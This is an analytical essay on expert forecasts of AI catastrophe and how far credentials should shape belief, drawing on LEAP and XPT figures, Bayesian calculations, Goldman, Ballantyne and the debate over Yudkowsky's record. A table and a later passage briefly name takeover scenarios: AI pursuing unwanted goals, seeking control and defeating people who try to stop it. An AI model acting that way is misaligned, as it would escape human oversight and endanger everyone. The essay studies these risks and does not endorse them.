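Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the LEAP panel forecast how likely AI disasters are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates for two scenarios. AI in 2030 is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI causes a catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

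| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both figures for 2100 are below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022, but this doesn't mean that experts have become less worried. The XPT didn't ask people to assume any particular rate of progress, and the institute recruited different experts for LEAP.

LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. So superforecasters don't seem generally reluctant to predict harm from AI. In the XPT, they differed from experts mainly over whether the harm would reach a large share of humanity.

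Panellists thought that such an event, if it happens at all, has a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Combined with the figures for 2050, this implies an overall chance of roughly 16–18% by 2031, a forecast that researchers will be able to score fairly soon. The score will provide little evidence about extinction, because an error in a power grid's control system could kill 50 people without making the end of humanity any more likely.

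### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should disregard all these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they start from the principle that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that uses a probability to justify restrictions must therefore be able to explain where the probability came from. Critics can reply that governments also have to judge the risk of nuclear escalation, for which there are very few past cases, and that a decision not to restrict AI exposes people to a risk that many reasonably don't accept.

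Narayanan and Kapoor next argue that neither past cases nor theory can supply the explanation. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of similar drivers. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate from many small impacts and use physics to work out how large an impact would have to be. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. That seems too strong, because they accept that the relevance of past cases is a matter of degree, and a loose comparison can still justify a rough range, though not a figure as precise as 0.38%.

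Without past cases or a theory, they argue, forecasters can only guess. In the XPT, a quarter of AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, at least a hundred times the figure that the lowest quarter of superforecasters gave. The wording of a question can shift estimates even more. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on XPT participants, because they were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view.

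Disagreement on this scale is a good reason not to rely on any single number, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. A rough range can be enough for a decision if the same policy makes sense at both ends. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance. But a policy that is justified at 20% may not be at 0.12%.

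Narayanan and Kapoor next argue that a forecaster's record can't show whose guesses to trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. They calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better Brier score, and conclude that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration.

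The number is that large because their two forecasters answer different questions, most of which aren't about rare events. If both answered the same questions, and the true chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about 1,000 questions would be enough. Only 38 have resolved in the XPT, but a long-running tournament could ask 1,000, so exaggeration of small risks is detectable in principle. Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is harder to answer. They compare trusting a good forecaster about AI extinction to trusting someone who has called elections correctly and then announces that aliens are about to land. The XPT's null correlation gives no reason to reject this comparison.

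Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting or AI safety, and some scoring rules penalize a forecaster far more for calling a real danger impossible than for exaggerating a small one. The first point is sound, but the second doesn't fit extinction, because nobody would be left to impose the penalty. A forecaster who cared only about the final score should say 0%, because the forecast can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom.

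They conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development. They add that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. As one reader of the essay objected, someone who thinks nobody can estimate this risk is in a poor position to say which policies would raise it.

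## How much weight a credential deserves

Step 4 of the argument from expertise is that because these people are able, their warnings deserve extra credence. Someone could grant the first three premises and still not know how much extra credence to give. A simple calculation suggests that a single expert's warning may deserve only a little extra.

### One expert's warning

Suppose an expert would warn of an AI catastrophe 60% of the time if the risk is real and 40% of the time if it isn't, and would reassure people the rest of the time. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the true ones. By Bayes' rule, a warning multiplies the odds that the risk is real by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and a reassurance multiplies them by 0.4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.67.

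| Reader's starting estimate | After one warning | After one reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 14% | 7% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% |

If Hinton warns, LeCun reassures and the same figures apply to both, the reader's estimate ends up where it started. Raising it from 10% to more than 50% would take six independent warnings and no reassurances.

The weight of an expert's warning depends on how many times more likely the expert is to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. For a structural engineer who says that a bridge is about to collapse, that ratio might be in the hundreds, because engineers rarely say that about sound bridges. With a ratio of 9, one warning about AI would raise a reader's estimate of the risk from 10% to 50%. But a high ratio needs evidence, and none exists for AI catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that the reader came across the expert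 by chance, and not in a group that people joined because they were already worried.

### When 59 people count as two

Many experts have warned about AI, but multiplying the odds that the risk is real by 1.5 for each of them would treat their warnings as independent and give absurd results. If all 59 people who answered the survey of AI safety leaders had issued the same warning, a reader who started at 10% would end at odds of nearly three billion to one that the risk is real.

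The philosopher Alvin Goldman explained what goes wrong. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing the followers, even though they are right exactly as often as the guru is. For two experts, X and Y, the combined ratio is

(chance that X warns if the risk is real ÷ chance if not) × (chance that Y then agrees if the risk is real ÷ chance if not)

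If Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not the risk is real, the second part equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. If Y agrees 80% of the time when the risk is real but only 60% when it isn't, the combined ratio rises from 1.5 to 2. Y's agreement could be informative in this way if Y ran a separate experiment or looked for flaws in X's reasoning that X hadn't considered. Gowers, who used to argue against the danger, is probably closer to this kind of expert than to a follower.

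Most experts fall somewhere between followers and strangers. If n people make estimates with equally large errors, and any two people's errors correlate at r, their average is as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent people. For 59 people and a correlation of 0.5, this is 59 ÷ 30, or about two.

| Correlation between errors | 59 people count as | 2,778 people count as |
|---|---|---|
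| 0 | 59 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 37 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

(The larger number is how many people answered the 2023 survey of AI authors.)

The correlations are also illustrative, and the formula is for averages of estimates, so using it to count warnings is only approximate. With a correlation of 0.5, the 59 warnings would raise the reader's probability from 10% to about 20%, because at that correlation no number of people can count as more than two independent people.

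Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they are likely to make the same mistakes. Fifty astronomers who agree on the date of an eclipse shouldn't be discounted for agreeing, because they agree on account of the evidence. People working on AI risk have often read the same books and worked for organisations with the same funders, which makes shared mistakes more likely. But sceptics influence each other too. Ten sceptics whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as 1.8 independent people, so they would almost cancel out the 59. Goldman thinks such dependence is very common among experts in the same field, even when they haven't directly influenced each other.

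### Goldman's five tests

Goldman's main subject was how someone who can't judge a technical dispute should choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence:

1. The arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other.
2. How many other experts agree with each of them.
3. What other experts think of their competence, including degrees and prizes.
4. Their interests and biases.
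5. Their track records.

Hinton and LeCun are a hard case for these tests, because their credentials are so similar.

Listeners without technical knowledge can assess some of their arguments, such as whether an AI system would need an urge to dominate before it sought control. But when LeCun says that engineers will build in safe objectives, only specialists can judge whether that would work. Goldman suggests that other listeners can still notice if one expert keeps rebutting the other and gets no answer. He warns against being impressed by quick, smooth replies, which may only show that someone is a practised debater. Neither LeCun nor his opponent has clearly failed to answer the other.

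Comparing Hinton and LeCun with other experts gives a slightly clearer result. The AI authors' median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5%, which is closer to LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% than to Hinton's 50% in percentage points, but much closer to Hinton's in odds. Hinton's odds are 19 times the authors', while the authors' are at least 500 times LeCun's. Odds seem the better measure for someone deciding whether the danger deserves any attention.

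In Goldman's account, a credential means that established experts think someone has mastered the field's methods and accepted facts. The committees that awarded the Turing Award and Hinton's Nobel Prize were judging work on neural networks, not whether people could control a superintelligence.

Goldman illustrates the influence of interests with a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias is the obvious explanation, although companies may also have paid for studies of their more promising drugs. LeCun worked for Meta for more than a decade and has since founded a company to develop an alternative to language models. Hinton left Google before speaking out about AI risk, so he probably has less money at stake, but he is famous for his warnings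 and has a reputation to protect.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence available, which fits the finding that past performance predicts accuracy better than personal traits. Laypeople can use them because claims that only experts can assess often become easy to check later. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can assess it today, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it on the day. Similarly, LeCun claimed that language models would never learn what happens to an object when someone pushes the table under it, and the public could later test this by asking a chatbot. That claim was wrong, and so was Hinton's prediction about radiologists. Both men were right about neural networks, so their records don't favour either of them much.

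Overall, the tests count against LeCun's near-certainty more than they support Hinton's 50%. Some philosophers doubt that such tests help at all. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 paper, argues against trying to settle these disputes by judging the experts' reliability. Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, claiming that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts have much the same biases. This view is too strong as a general rule, since experts clearly beat the public on several questions about COVID-19, but it is more plausible for events that nobody has had a chance to practise forecasting.

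### Which field does AI catastrophe belong to?

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Researchers tested the treatment and found it didn't work. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) uses Pauling as an example of a trespasser, an expert who passes judgement in a field where they lack competence. Ballantyne argues that competence requires both enough of a field's evidence and the skill to interpret it.

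No single field covers the question of whether AI will cause human extinction, so the critics who accuse Hinton of trespassing when he talks about it are wrong to assume that it belongs to someone else's field. Ballantyne calls questions like this "hybridized", meaning that answering them takes evidence or skills from several fields. His example is the extinction of the dinosaurs, which takes palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers to explain, and forecasting an AI catastrophe takes at least as many kinds of expert.

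| Part of the forecast | Some relevant fields |
|---|---|
| Will anyone build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything? | Machine learning, chip manufacturing, economics |
| Would it pursue goals that people don't want? | Machine learning, philosophy |
| Could it defeat people who tried to stop it? | Computer security, military strategy, politics |
| Would everyone die? | Biology, nuclear weapons, public health |

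Hinton and LeCun are experts on the first part and on some of the second, but this expertise can still leave the overall probability very uncertain. Suppose an expert knows that the first part has a probability of 90%, but can only place the second between 10% and 90%, and the last two together in the same range. Multiplying these gives an overall probability anywhere from 0.9% to 73%.

Everyone who forecasts the whole event is therefore working partly outside their expertise, including LeCun when he dismisses it. This also somewhat weakens Michael I. Jordan's complaint that many of the people who worry about AI come from philosophy and the humanities, since engineers have no special training in politics or war.

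Ballantyne considers three excuses a trespasser might offer. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. He accepts this for astrology, but points out that declaring a field worthless is much easier than knowing that it is. A machine-learning researcher who dismisses AI safety research without having read any cannot justifiably use this excuse. The second is that evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the question. If it did, it would be odd for well-informed people to still be arguing about it.

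The last excuse, that skills transfer, matters most for mathematicians and physicists who warn about AI, and the evidence for it is mixed. In a classic experiment, boys in Cincinnati shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when its depth changed. But the new task was very similar to the old one. In another study, historians interpreted conflicting documents about a battle in the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, historians of other subjects somewhat worse, and school pupils worst. People can also apply a skill where it doesn't belong. When researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number.

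A mathematician's judgement on AI catastrophe is probably worth more than a random person's and less than the judgement of someone who has also studied the other relevant fields. Ballantyne advises experts who make claims outside their field to learn the other field, confine themselves to the part they know, or work with people who know the rest. They can also make their claims conditional. For example, a machine-learning researcher could say that if nobody finds a way to check an AI system's goals, companies will deploy systems with goals they don't understand, and leave others to judge the consequences.

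The economist Noah Smith objects to the idea of epistemic trespassing in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This is a good question about AI, since a discipline could claim the subject without ever having forecast anything like it correctly. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have a good defence more often than most philosophers think, but only if they know whom to defer to and take those people's opinions very seriously.

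### Judging the argument or the person

Yudkowsky has long argued that a good enough argument makes the speaker's authority almost irrelevant. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who know those arguments come to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist. But someone who already has the arguments, and can judge them, doesn't need that evidence:

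P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

A credential can be evidence that a forecast is accurate, because people who hold one are more likely to know the subject. But a reader who can already see how well the forecaster knows the subject learns nothing more from the credential.

Yudkowsky accepts that in practice nobody can completely ignore authority. An expert is more likely to know about contrary evidence the argument leaves out, and may rely on intuitions that take decades to acquire. Yudkowsky's formula also applies only to listeners who can follow the argument. Someone who can't tell a sound technical argument from an impressive-sounding one still has to judge the speaker.

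Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has worked on preventing pandemics, defended nearly the opposite position in 2017. He argued that in most cases people should give hardly any weight to the view they find most persuasive, and should instead adopt something like an idealised consensus of experts. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill and get different answers. Neither has good reason to think the other made the mistake. Someone who disagrees with most experts is in a worse position than either friend, because the experts are probably better at the task.

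Lewis's advice works best where there is a consensus to adopt. The median expert in the XPT gave a probability of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did, and the AI safety leaders seem more worried still. A modest person still has to use judgement to decide which group to follow.

Yudkowsky's and Lewis's positions are closer than they look. Yudkowsky's formula is correct for a listener who understands the argument, and Lewis's main point is that people often think they understand an argument when they don't. Lewis also recommends tracking two probabilities, one based on a person's own reasoning and one that also takes everyone else's opinion into account. If experts published only the second kind, they would partly be repeating each other, and a listener who averaged their answers would count the same opinions several times.

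### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

After Garfinkel (2022), *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, AI safety researchers argued at length about why an author's old mistakes should matter if arguments matter more than their authors. Ben Garfinkel, who put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI this century in the low to middle single digits, thought that many people were adopting Yudkowsky's much higher estimates out of respect for him. He argued that they should give those estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who seemed clever and had thought about the subject for a reasonable time.

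Garfinkel's evidence was a list of claims about which Yudkowsky seemed to have been overconfident. In his late teens and early twenties, for instance, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade. Later he relied on arguments in which AI improves extremely suddenly, which many researchers have since found less convincing. Garfinkel also argued that being first to an idea doesn't make someone the best judge of whether it is true. A pioneer may be attached to the theory, or may have reached it early by believing more than the evidence supported.

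Garfinkel described his examples of Yudkowsky's mistakes as cherry-picked. One critic replied that the only two that provided much evidence came from the same early stage of Yudkowsky's career. Cherry-picked mistakes can show that someone is capable of serious overconfidence, but not how often they are wrong. Garfinkel later conceded that he should have defended his conclusion about deference more fully or presented the post simply as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

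Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, made a more basic objection. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that people with spotless records have mostly avoided making big claims. He saw deference as mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and thought Yudkowsky had been better at identifying those ideas than almost anyone. Ngo also pointed out that the effective altruism movement had shifted strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade.

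Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, answered that this suits people whose job is to find new ideas, but people making decisions now need the numbers. Preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity is of little use if AI will wipe it out anyway. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%. At that figure, work on such pandemics would matter in only one world in 10,000, compared with more than half of worlds if the chance is below 50%, as Shah thought. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was about 95%, but the work would still matter in only one world in 20.

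Ngo then proposed dividing resources between several people's worldviews and giving each worldview the most influence over the decisions that matter most under it. This way, nobody has to settle on a single probability. Shah thought this was reasonable but pointed out that the shares still matter. Cutting one worldview's share from 50% to 30% would redirect a fifth of the resources.

Garfinkel and Shah seem right about probabilities, and Ngo about ideas. A record of overconfidence is a good reason to treat someone's 95% as a much lower figure, but not to reject the argument that an AI system would seek control as a means to other goals, which readers can examine for themselves. For readers who can't, the record does matter, because an overconfident author is more likely to have overlooked a serious objection. The record should also include successes, such as Yudkowsky's comparatively good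 forecast of when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### A reason to listen and a reason to believe

A credential can be a reason to hear an argument, or a reason to accept the probability estimate that comes with the argument. The first use needs much weaker evidence, because a wrong belief about extinction could do far more harm than a few hours spent listening.

Suppose a newspaper editor receives hundreds of warnings a year, of which 2% are sound, and has time to investigate only ten. If 60% of the sound warnings and 40% of the others come from people with strong credentials, investigating only credentialed warnings raises the share that are sound to about 3%. The filter is worth using because the editor will find 50% more sound warnings on average with the same amount of work, but should still expect any given warning to be wrong.

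Scott Alexander used credentials in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* mainly to get people to listen. He listed eminent researchers who had expressed concern, partly in reply to a list from Ramez Naam. He set strict criteria for inclusion, such as being a full professor at a good school with many highly cited papers. The list was a good answer to anyone who thought that no serious researcher worried about AI, but it was no help in judging whether the risk was 1% or 50%. The mathematicians' letter to the president of the Royal Society is useful in the same way.

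A strict filter on credentials would have excluded Yudkowsky, who never went to university and was among the first to develop the arguments that Hinton and Bengio now take seriously. In the editor's example, 40% of the sound warnings come from people without strong credentials. An editor who wants to find those warnings has to judge some arguments on their merits.

### Cliques, money and status

People who distrust credentials often err in the opposite direction by concluding that the danger isn't real because the people warning about AI know each other or profit from the warnings. Even if 59 people all copy one member of their group, their warnings still count as one person's. They would raise a reader's estimate of the danger from 10% to 14%, rather than to near-certainty, but wouldn't lower it below 10%.

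An expert's interests can also weaken their warning as evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an expert will say whatever benefits them, and otherwise they warn 60% of the time if the risk is real and 40% if not, as before. If they benefit from warning, they will warn 80% of the time when the risk is real and 70% when it isn't. A reader who starts at 10% should then raise their estimate to only about 11% after a warning. If the expert were certain to warn regardless, the estimate should stay at 10%. It should fall only if the expert were more likely to warn when the risk was not real than when it was, and a financial interest alone doesn't make that so.

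The same figures apply to a sceptic who benefits from reassuring people, so the reassurance lowers the reader's estimate only from 10% to 9%. Many sceptics have such an interest. Regulation could reduce the value of a sceptic's shares in an AI company, and a commentator known for criticising AI hype would lose readers by endorsing a warning. Some people, such as an AI company's staff, have interests on both sides. They may gain if the public thinks their product is extraordinarily powerful, and lose if governments restrict it for the same reason.

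Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is harder for outsiders to detect than one person's financial interest. Researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate how strong their evidence is, and colleagues with the same incentive won't correct them. AI safety organisations raise money by persuading donors that the danger is serious, and AI companies raise much more by persuading investors that it is manageable.
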